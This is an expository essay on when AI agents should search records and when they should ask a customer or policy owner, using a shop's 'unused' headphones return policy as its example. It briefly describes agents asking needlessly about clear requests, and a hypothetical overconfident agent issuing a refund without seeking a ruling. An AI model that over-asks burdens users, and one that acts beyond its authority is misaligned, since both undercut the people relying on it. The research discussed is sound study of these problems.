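Wang and colleagues worked out when an agent should stop searching for a missing requirement and ask about it. Their model divides time into equal periods. In each period, the agent can search its records or do work that doesn't depend on the requirement. It can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available. For example, the missing requirement could be the meaning of "unused", if somebody at the shop may already have decided what it means and left a note.

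The agent doesn't know whether there is a note to find. Let p be the probability that there is, and α the probability that one search finds it if it exists. Each failed search makes it more likely that there is no note. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The top line is the probability that the note exists, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom line is the probability that k searches fail for any reason. If p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success falls quickly:

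| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next search succeeds | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Suppose the agent has no other work to do. Each period of delay costs 1 (w), each search costs 0.1 (c), and the person's time to answer costs 1 (η). The person is available in half of all periods (a = 0.5). Submitting a question also carries a fee because it interrupts the person, even if the agent later withdraws the question. The best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches. That number is zero if the fee is 1.5 or less, one if it is 3, three if it is 8, and six if it is 60.

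The agent can keep searching after it has asked, whenever the person is busy. This is worthwhile if:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The bracket is what a successful search would save. Here that is 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait, so the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above one in thirty, which means stopping after five failed searches. The submission fee doesn't appear because the agent has already paid it. A search also costs less once the agent has asked, because it fills time the agent would have spent waiting. Before asking, a search delays the question by a period and so costs 1.1 in all.

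Language models often keep searching when they should ask. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with deliberately ambiguous steps, such as a description that fits more than one person or thing. A simulated user would provide a clue if the agent asked. Across nine models and 146 ambiguous steps, agents got 93.4% of the steps right on average when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed immediately, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed.

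The agents chose their own approach, so they may have searched more on the harder steps. The researchers also wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity, which makes asking look especially effective. But Tao and colleagues point out that an agent that searches repeatedly has often already found several candidates, so it has detected the problem but still doesn't ask.

### Why asking early can be better

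An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, as in the earlier purchasing example. Wang and colleagues show when this happens in a simpler version of their model, where a single search settles whether the note exists. Suppose there is an even chance that it does, the submission fee is 1, and the other costs stay the same. The expected costs are then:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is busy |
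|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search first if it has no other work. If it has one period of work left, it should ask at once, because it can do that work while the person answers, but a search would delay the work. Asking first means the person has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%. With these values, the extra work changes the best first step if the chance that the note exists is between 0.42 and 0.525.

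This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking at once would cost 4.00, and the agent with work left should search first. The option to withdraw therefore makes the agent ask sooner and the person answer more often, yet it lowers the total cost. Wang and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't judge its agents only by how rarely they ask. When they allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

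At a returns desk, looking up the purchase date counts as independent work in this sense because the date matters under both readings, but getting a photo does not count because wear is irrelevant if the policy owner chooses reading B.

### Several agents and one policy owner

A shop may have many agents and only one policy owner. Wang and colleagues also consider several agents that share a person who can answer one question per period. They prove that no method is optimal in every situation if it scores each question by its own urgency and the chance that a search will answer it, then always takes the question with the highest score.

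The proof uses three tasks, X, Y and Z. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for X, 1 for Y and 0.5 for Z. A search has a 75% chance of answering X's question and a 10% chance of answering Y's, but it cannot answer Z's. The person is always available. If only X and Y are waiting, it is slightly better for the person to answer X first, with a penalty of 6.10 against 6.14. Once Z joins them, it is better to answer Y first, with a penalty of 7.36 against 7.65. While the person answers Y, X's agent can search and will probably succeed, which leaves the person free for Z. If the person answers X first, Y and Z will probably both still need an answer.

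The best choice therefore depends on every waiting task, and the number of combinations grows too fast to check them all. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves each task exactly as if it had the person to itself, then each pair of tasks exactly as if those two shared the person. The penalty for sharing is how much the pair's total penalty exceeds the sum of the two separate penalties. Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty for sharing is 2. The policy adds these sharing penalties to the separate ones to estimate the total penalty of each possible next step. It takes the step with the lowest estimate, observes the result and calculates again.

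In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking in order of urgency, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than working until blocked, searching once and then asking. The full policy saved only 1.1% compared with a version that ignored the price of sharing, so with a few agents most of the saving comes from weighing each agent's search against its question. In a separate set of simulations, accounting for sharing saved more as agents were added, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

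The policy needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. With moderate errors in these estimates, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but in the worst case the cost was about 10% above.

Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with agents running on the language model gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, which included the limit only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager. The policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, although it tied with two simpler policies in the setting where the manager was always available and searching had a high cost.

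When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved 11.2% compared with the version that ignored sharing. Its agents averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while the other version's agents never searched and asked all four questions. The test covered only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them. The agents made no mistakes in judging whether a document settled the time limit, so the differences came entirely from when they searched and asked. A returns agent may find it harder to tell whether an old email about "unused" goods amounts to a ruling.

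The model also assumes that every task needs its own answer. If five agents are waiting to learn what "unused" means, one ruling can answer them all, so the shop should combine their questions before deciding which to put to the policy owner first.

### Scoring the question itself

In that model, each agent already knows what to ask, but other systems also have to find a useful question. The agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built lists several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates how a user with each of those wishes would answer, updates the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be. It compares that estimate with the burden on the user, who can set limits on how much they read and write.

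They tested this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for a user with unstated preferences about ingredients and serving. When the agent had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the current user's. A model trained specifically for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In this test, the new agent had to ask all its questions before acting, so the result doesn't show how well it would alternate between questions and lookups, as a returns agent often must.

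#### Training models to ask useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model during training for questions that draw out useful replies. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a second model that stays fixed throughout training. This model estimates the probability of the known correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

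Li and colleagues call this measure counterfactual information gain. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" may only lead the user to repeat the request, so the gain is near zero.

A model that never asks would never receive this reward, so the researchers added another. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no points for not asking about a clear request.

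The main test used questions about financial tables. One asked for a company's operating loss carryforward without specifying the year, but the table gave figures for two years. The larger of the two trained models scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answers, up from 0.581 before this stage of training. After training, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. About 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. If the same is true of the test questions, roughly three in five of the questions it asked about were already clear.

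Without the information-gain reward, the model's score on questions where it had asked for clarification fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Without the other reward, it asked for clarification on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward, but the model being trained also estimates the probabilities. They tested the trained model on τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Cao audited. Adding it to agents built on five language models raised their success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average.

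In a separate comparison, agents completed 15.4% of tasks without clarifying questions and 17.8% with the trained model's help. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, agents completed only 13.2% of tasks, so a question can sound sensible without helping the agent finish the task.

It is less clear whether the model that estimates the gain has to stay fixed. Li and colleagues' score dropped from 0.795 to 0.607 when the model in training estimated its own gain, but Deng and colleagues got an improvement that way on a different kind of task.

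Both methods require the correct answer or the user's true goal during training. For missing facts, a shop could meet this requirement by hiding the activation log from the agent and rewarding questions that recover its contents. A contested meaning has no correct answer until the policy owner gives a ruling, so the shop would have only past rulings to train on.

#### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

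*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) changes only the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent gives one number for its confidence in its next action and another for its uncertainty about the request. The second number is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if this second number is 0.5 or higher. With only one confidence score, a request for "a shirt" with no size given could get the same score as a complete request that is hard to fulfil.

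The tests used online shopping and household tasks, and half of the requests lacked a detail. Agents were measured by F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On the household tasks, the average F1 score across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than when the agent could also see its earlier scores.

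The improvement was very uneven. GPT-5.1 recognised 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. Across all the benchmarks, agents completed slightly fewer tasks than they did with a single score (27.0% against 28.6%). Matsnev found that some agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action.

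Neither number measures uncertainty about a rule. A customer may clearly request a refund for a particular pair of headphones, and the agent may be confident that it needs a photo, only because it hasn't noticed reading B. A shop could ask the agent for a third number, how likely the policy is to have more than one defensible reading, and use it to decide when to escalate. Matsnev did not test this, and the results give some reason to expect that another number would distract the agent further. A fixed cutoff such as 0.5 also doesn't account for how much a ruling costs.

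### When the answers are wrong

These systems mostly assume that the person answering gives correct information, but clients often give their lawyers an incomplete or mistaken account. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models handle such accounts, using 461 cases built from Chinese and US court opinions. A model plays a lawyer who interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns, then writes a memo analysing the case. The client answers from personal beliefs, and about 69% of the facts in the cases are disputed.

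GLM-5.1 covered 76.6% of the facts the researchers had listed, but scored only 0.360 on inquiry, which measures whether a model asked the follow-up and verification questions that legal experts considered necessary. Clients volunteer some facts, so a model can record a lot of information without checking it. GLM-5.1 then scored 0.504 for handling the facts correctly in its memo and 0.331 for resolving the legal issues. GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. It covered 83.7% of the facts and scored 0.576 on inquiry and 0.562 for legal reasoning overall. Language models did the scoring, using lists experts had written.

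One failure especially relevant to an unclear rule is that the model accepts a client's mistaken legal theory and asks only questions that could confirm it. A returns agent could do the same if a customer writes, "They're unused, there isn't a mark on them." That sentence contains both a fact and an argument for reading A. An agent that accepts both will ask for a photo and not open the log.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk, although these clients may need the most guidance. The benchmark is closer to the combined case than the others are, because the lawyer must decide which facts matter while still gathering them. But a court has already decided each case, and the lawyer cannot ask anyone for a ruling.

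### A design for two people who answer different questions

The systems described so far generally deal with one kind of unknown, such as a missing requirement or the user's intention, and all of them have only one person to ask. The following untested design combines parts of these systems to deal with both readings and facts, and can ask both a customer and a policy owner.

The agent begins with a probability for every combination of reading r and facts f, written b(r, f). After it uses a remedy and gets an answer, it updates each probability:

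new b(r, f) ∝ b(r, f) × P(answer | remedy, r, f)

The symbol ∝ means the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. The last term is the chance of getting that answer if the combination is true. It can allow for mistakes, such as customers who forget they switched their headphones on.

This term also helps the agent ask the right person. A customer who wants a refund for a spotless pair will probably argue for reading A whichever reading the policy owner would choose, so the agent can predict that asking the customer what "unused" means would not change its probabilities.

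#### Why the probabilities have to be joint

Suppose the log shows an activation, and the agent doesn't know whether the headphones show wear. With the earlier figures, A has a probability of 0.6 and wear has a probability of 0.2. The policy owner looks at the headphones on the counter and says only, "Refuse this one." If the owner is applying either A or B, the probabilities change as follows:

| Combination | Before the refusal | After the refusal |
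|---|---|---|
| A, no wear | 0.48 | 0 |
| A, wear | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| B, no wear | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| B, wear | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The agent has learned something about both gaps from one answer. The probability of B rises from 0.40 to 0.77, and the probability of wear rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The two are now connected, because if A is the right reading, the headphones must be worn. An agent that kept separate probabilities for the reading and the wear would miss this connection and still give a 14% chance to A with no wear, which the refusal has ruled out.

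#### Updating the list of material facts

After each answer, the agent also updates the list of material facts it keeps for each reading. Once it finds an activation in the log, B's list is empty and A's list contains only wear.

The policy owner's answer can also make another fact relevant. If the owner allows a brief trial, for example, the agent may have to go back to the log to check the length of use. The agent should therefore reserve some probability for readings it hasn't thought of. If it gives them a probability of zero, the update will leave them at zero even after the policy owner has chosen one.

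#### Separate costs for the customer and the policy owner

The agent then compares the expected cost of acting now with the expected cost of each remedy, including whatever it would have to do afterwards. Let V(b) be the lowest expected cost given the current probabilities b:

V(b) = the lower of the expected cost of acting now and the lowest value, over all remedies, of [cost of the remedy + average V after its answer]

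Some remedies take the customer's time and others take the policy owner's, so the shop has to decide how much a minute of each is worth. If it counts only its own staff's time, asking for a photo will appear to take no time, and the agent will ask every customer for one. The shop could also limit how many requests the agent may make to each customer.

Suppose the agent must be certain of the outcome, a photo costs 3, and the agent has just found an activation in the log. As before, asking for a ruling first costs E + 1.8 on average, where E is the cost of the ruling. Getting the photo first costs 3 + 0.8E on average, because a photo showing wear would settle the case under either reading. If E is 5, the agent should ask for the ruling first (6.8 against 7.0). If E has risen to 10 because the policy owner has just gone on leave, the agent should get the photo first (11.0 against 11.8). An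 agent with a fixed branching plan would ask for the ruling first in both situations.

The agent has to calculate more than one step ahead, or it could fail to ask for a ruling that is useful only when combined with a fact. For a policy with many interlocking exceptions, it would need to approximate this calculation. The pairwise method that Wang and colleagues propose is one possible model, but its guarantees apply to tasks that compete for a person's time, not to readings that determine which facts matter.

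The weakest part of the design is likely the probabilities, because a language model would have to supply many of them. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark tested. Suppose a pair is spotless but its log shows an activation, a ruling costs 5, and a wrong refund costs 20. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.6, an immediate refund has an expected cost of 8, so it asks for a ruling. If it is overconfident and gives A a probability of 0.95, the expected cost appears to be only 1, and it pays the refund without asking.

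The shop can prevent this by forbidding the agent to act until the case passes the outcome check, whatever probabilities the agent gives the readings. The agent would then use its probabilities only to choose the order of remedies, so a bad estimate might waste somebody's time but would not decide the customer's case.

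## What to send to the policy owner, and what to do while waiting

An agent that can't act until a case passes the outcome check will sometimes need a ruling from the policy owner, and a badly written question can make that ruling cost more. Suppose each exchange with the owner costs 5, and the agent asks only "Are these headphones unused?" If the owner writes back one time in three to ask whether they show wear, a ruling costs about 6.7 on average, which is enough in the earlier calculation to make facts first cheaper than the branching plan. A complete question keeps the cost at 5. It also makes the order less important, because the owner can rule on a fact the agent hasn't yet confirmed.

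### The English case stated

English magistrates' courts, which try less serious crimes, have a standard way to put such a question. Under the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, a party who thinks the magistrates got the law wrong can ask them to "state a case" for the High Court. The magistrates write a short document giving their decision, the question of law, a brief history, the facts they found and each side's arguments. They leave out the evidence behind those facts, unless the question is whether there was enough of it. The High Court can send an inadequate document back for amendment.

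*Fisher v Bell*, a 1960 High Court case, shows how narrow the question can be. A Bristol shopkeeper had put a flick knife in his window with a price ticket, and a statute made it an offence to offer such a knife for sale. Nobody disputed the display, so the only question was whether it counted as an offer for sale. The court held that it did not, because in contract law a window display merely invites customers to make an offer. Parliament amended the statute the next year to cover displays.

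An agent can copy the form of a case stated, but it has to send its question earlier than magistrates do. Magistrates can state a case only after they have finished it, whereas the agent asks for a ruling so that it can finish. The agent may therefore be missing some facts, and it has to say which.

### Authorities that refuse hypothetical questions

Tax authorities answer questions in advance. A US taxpayer planning a transaction can ask the Internal Revenue Service for a letter ruling on how the law will treat it. The request must give all the relevant facts, and the agency encourages applicants to point out legal authorities that go against their position. It has long refused to rule on hypothetical situations or on alternative plans for a transaction. Britain's HM Revenue and Customs similarly expects a genuine point of uncertainty and doesn't give tax-planning advice through its clearance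 service.

These limits save staff time and make it harder for people to use rulings to find out how far they can go without breaking a rule. A question about a real pair of headphones with one unconfirmed fact raises neither concern, since the pair either shows wear or doesn't. Asking about all four combinations of wear and activation is closer to a hypothetical question, so the agent should explain that the answer will also apply to later returns.

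### A sample escalation

Suppose the agent has opened the log but has no photo. It could send the policy owner this:

| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to refund headphones that a customer is returning as "unused" |
| Known facts | Bought six days ago, within the 30-day limit (order record). One activation, lasting 2 hours 40 minutes (complete log). |
| Missing fact | Whether the headphones show wear. A photo would take the customer about five minutes and would probably arrive tomorrow. |
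| Policy text | Returned items must be "unused". The policy doesn't define the word, and a search found no earlier ruling. |
| Reading A | "Unused" means showing no wear. Refund if the photo shows no wear; otherwise refuse. |
| Reading B | "Unused" means never switched on. Refuse whatever the photo shows. |
| Question | If headphones show no wear but someone has used them for an evening, should the shop refund them? If neither reading is right, what should the test be? |
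| If the fact stays missing | What should happen if the customer can't send a usable photo? |
| Scope | Does the answer cover later returns, and which products? |
| Timing | The return stays open until you answer. The customer expects an update on Friday. |

The agent gives the source of each fact so that the owner can judge how reliable it is. It leaves out the customer's story, for the reasons given earlier, but includes the length of use in case the owner favours a brief trial.

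If the agent thinks one reading is better supported, it can add the evidence, such as the shop's restocking practice. It should also include evidence against its view, as the US tax agency encourages applicants to do.

### Conditional rulings

The owner might reply, "If activated but unworn, refund." This conditional ruling settles the question of meaning before the agent has every fact. The agent can now ask for the photo and finish the case itself, giving a refund if the photo shows no wear and refusing if it does, since both readings already led to a refusal for worn items. If the owner had said "refuse", the agent could have closed the case without asking for a photo.

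With the earlier figures, this answer covers four out of five of the pairs on which the readings disagree. It doesn't settle what to do with the remaining fifth, which show wear but have never been switched on. The owner may have adopted reading A, which would mean refusing them, but might instead consider headphones unused if they pass either test, in which case the shop should refund the scratched pair too.

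Asking the owner for a reason helps here. "Refund, because we can sell them as new" suggests that a scratched pair should fail, while "refund, because the customer hardly used them" suggests that it might pass.

"Refund this one" is narrower still. A US letter ruling has much the same limit, since other taxpayers can't use it as precedent, and the taxpayer who received it can't rely on it if the real facts differ materially from those in the request. A ruling can also be too broad. If the owner writes "anything without wear can come back" while thinking of over-ear headphones, the agent may apply it to earbuds that the shop can't hygienically resell. The agent should save the ruling with the facts it sent, so that a later reader can see what the owner had in mind.

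### While the agent waits

While waiting, the agent can gather facts that matter on every reading of the rule. For the headphones, it can check whether the serial number matches the pair the shop sold and find out how the customer paid. The photo matters only under reading A, so whether to request it now depends on how harmful a delay would be, as the earlier comparison of waiting times showed.

It can also take steps that keep both outcomes possible. It can record that the customer asked within the 30-day limit, so that the limit doesn't run out while the owner decides. It can save a copy of the log. If the headphones have already arrived, it can ask the warehouse to set them aside and not reset them. It should also tell the customer when to expect news.

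Some interim steps look reversible but decide the matter in practice. A "provisional" refund amounts to adopting reading A, because the shop will seldom get the money back. Reselling the headphones while the question is open means the shop can't return them to the customer if it later refuses the refund. Doing nothing can also decide the matter, because a customer who needs the money to buy a different pair may give up after two weeks, which has the same effect as a refusal.

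English courts face this problem when someone asks for an order that will apply until trial. They usually avoid judging at that stage who is likely to win. But in *NWL v Woods* (1979), which concerned industrial action against a ship, the House of Lords held that the likely outcome at trial does matter if the interim decision would in practice end the dispute. If waiting would likewise decide the case, an agent should tell the owner so, ask for an urgent answer, and not treat silence as a ruling.

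### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model that is unsure what a user intends should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When taking actions rather than just talking, it should be more cautious and try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

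For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, the model lists its assumptions, including a $4,000 budget, before booking anything for a user's business trip to London. If a task turns out to need more than they agreed on, the model must ask, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. But OpenAI warns that constant requests to confirm trivial steps can teach people to approve everything automatically. A policy owner who gets forty escalations a day may also start approving them automatically.

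Under the guidance on side effects, the model should prefer steps it can easily undo itself to steps the user would have to undo. For example, if asked to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. If it is still uncertain, it may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result is acceptable across the plausible scenarios and carries no significant unapproved risk. This test resembles the outcome check but is less strict, because the outcome check requires every reading to give the same result.

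Instructions from the business that deploys the model outrank those from its users, and a user's arguments shouldn't change how the model interprets higher-ranking instructions. So a customer can't settle a shop's policy by insisting that "unused" means spotless. But OpenAI tells the model to resolve ambiguous instructions by considering what the higher authority and the purpose of the situation imply. If a shop wants its agent to ask the policy owner for a ruling instead, it has to say so and give the agent a way to reach them.

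OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another on 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight. That update could affect the rules described here.

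*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) gives similar advice to the AI model Claude. It tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification when the request is genuinely ambiguous. If a business's instructions didn't anticipate a situation, Claude should consider what the business would most plausibly want. Anthropic prefers Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, and the best time to pause is usually just before a destructive action.

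When the agent works out what the business would most plausibly want, it is forecasting the ruling, as it did when it calculated the 0.8 probability from the shop's restocking practice. That forecast is a sensible basis for a reversible step, but a weaker one for a refund or a refusal if the agent could have asked.

### Learning from corrections

Once the policy owner has ruled, that ruling has to reach the next agent that encounters the clause. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a memory designed for this. They distinguish an agent that breaks the written policy from one that follows it when the organisation wanted something else. In the second case, remembering past successes only reinforces the mistake.

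After each task, a second model reads a record of what the agent did and a developer's comment on what should have happened. It then adds or revises an entry for that kind of action, such as cancelling an insured flight. The entry lists when it applies, what to check, who qualifies, what to do, and how this differs from the written policy.

The researchers used ten airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench family in which the official answer departed from the written policy. They wrote three variants of each: a simpler one, one with a different customer and a more complicated one. The agent met these variants immediately after the original task. For Gemini-3-Pro on the airline variants, the type of feedback made a large difference:

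| What the agent had to learn from | Success in a single run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail only | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| A clarification written by a person | 90% | 87% |

With explanations, PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap between no memory and the human clarification in single runs, but only about 55% when all four runs had to succeed. An agent that is told only that it failed can't tell which clause it misunderstood. The level of detail also mattered, since another memory system that learned from failures but stored lessons about whole tasks reached 23% in single runs.

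One entry needed two corrections. The airline's policy gave insured passengers a full refund if they cancelled for "health or weather reasons", but the official answer to one task also allowed other reasons. The agent broadened its entry, then allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. The second correction distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. In one variant, however, the passenger cancels because of a "change of plans", which could be either, so the corrected entry still leaves that case unclear. A shop should expect its first definition of "unused" to need correcting too, and to leave some cases unclear even then.

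These scores show that the agent learned the benchmark's answers, which may not be what a policy owner would choose. Other auditors had treated the same mismatches as mistakes in the answer key. One mismatch concerns compensation for a delayed flight. Choi and colleagues expect the agent to offer it to a passenger who declines to change or cancel the booking, but according to Cao's account of the benchmark's later repair, a passenger who will never change or cancel gets nothing. An agent could learn either rule and apply it consistently, and there is no real airline to ask which one it meant.

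### Rewriting a rule until interpreters agree

PolicyBank's measure of consistency depends on an answer key. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* instead uses entropy, which is zero whenever the interpreters agree, even if they are wrong. The researchers tried two ways of lowering entropy, using 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots.

The first was to leave the rule alone and constrain the interpreters. Five language models judged whether chatbot replies complied with rules adapted from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the 56 rules in a preliminary test, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers took the five most disputed rules and told every model to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from 12 based on legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly.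 The models generally disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. But the benefit varied, and only a few of the methods helped with the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

The second was to rewrite the rule. A single model played 12 interpreters by applying each method in turn, while another model revised five disputed rules to reduce the disagreement. For scale, one dissenter among 12 gives an entropy of about 0.41. Three of the results were:

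| Original rule for a reply | Revised rule | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |

Seven people compared the revisions with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected versions. But the second revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a duty not to promote it. A reply containing a pancake recipe doesn't promote torture, but interpreters could disagree about whether it discourages it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from holding ordinary replies to a weaker requirement. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision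 matches what the rulemaker intended.

If the headphone shop replaces "unused" with "showing no visible wear", interpreters will agree that a spotless pair with an evening's use qualifies, whereas if it writes "never switched on", they will agree that the pair doesn't. Entropy is close to zero with either wording, so it can't help the shop choose between them. Agreement about the original wording isn't much better evidence of what the owner meant, because interpreters can share a bias. All five models in the study leaned towards broad interpretations on average.

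The measure is more useful after the ruling. The shop can then draft a definition that expresses the owner's answer, give it to several models with a range of returns, and see whether they all reach the outcomes the owner wants. If the models disagree, the wording needs more work, and if they agree on the wrong outcome, the draft is clear but doesn't match the ruling.

### Repairing the policy

An entry in an agent's memory settles later cases only for agents that share that memory. A sentence in the policy, such as "'Unused' means showing no visible wear, even if someone has switched the item on", is also available to counter staff, and to customers before they buy. Cao argues that in benchmarks, one clarifying sentence also covers tasks nobody has written yet, which repairs to individual tasks can't do.

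A definition that applies to more products can also cause more mistakes. One written for headphones might work for cameras but fail for mattresses, so the shop should test it on past returns of several products before publishing it.

The shop's software may also apply one reading of the rule. In the benchmark's retail policy, Cao found it unclear whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it, but the software blocked this, so the question never affected an agent's result. If a shop's returns system automatically rejects every serial number with an activation, it will keep applying reading B even after the owner has chosen A and somebody has corrected the policy.
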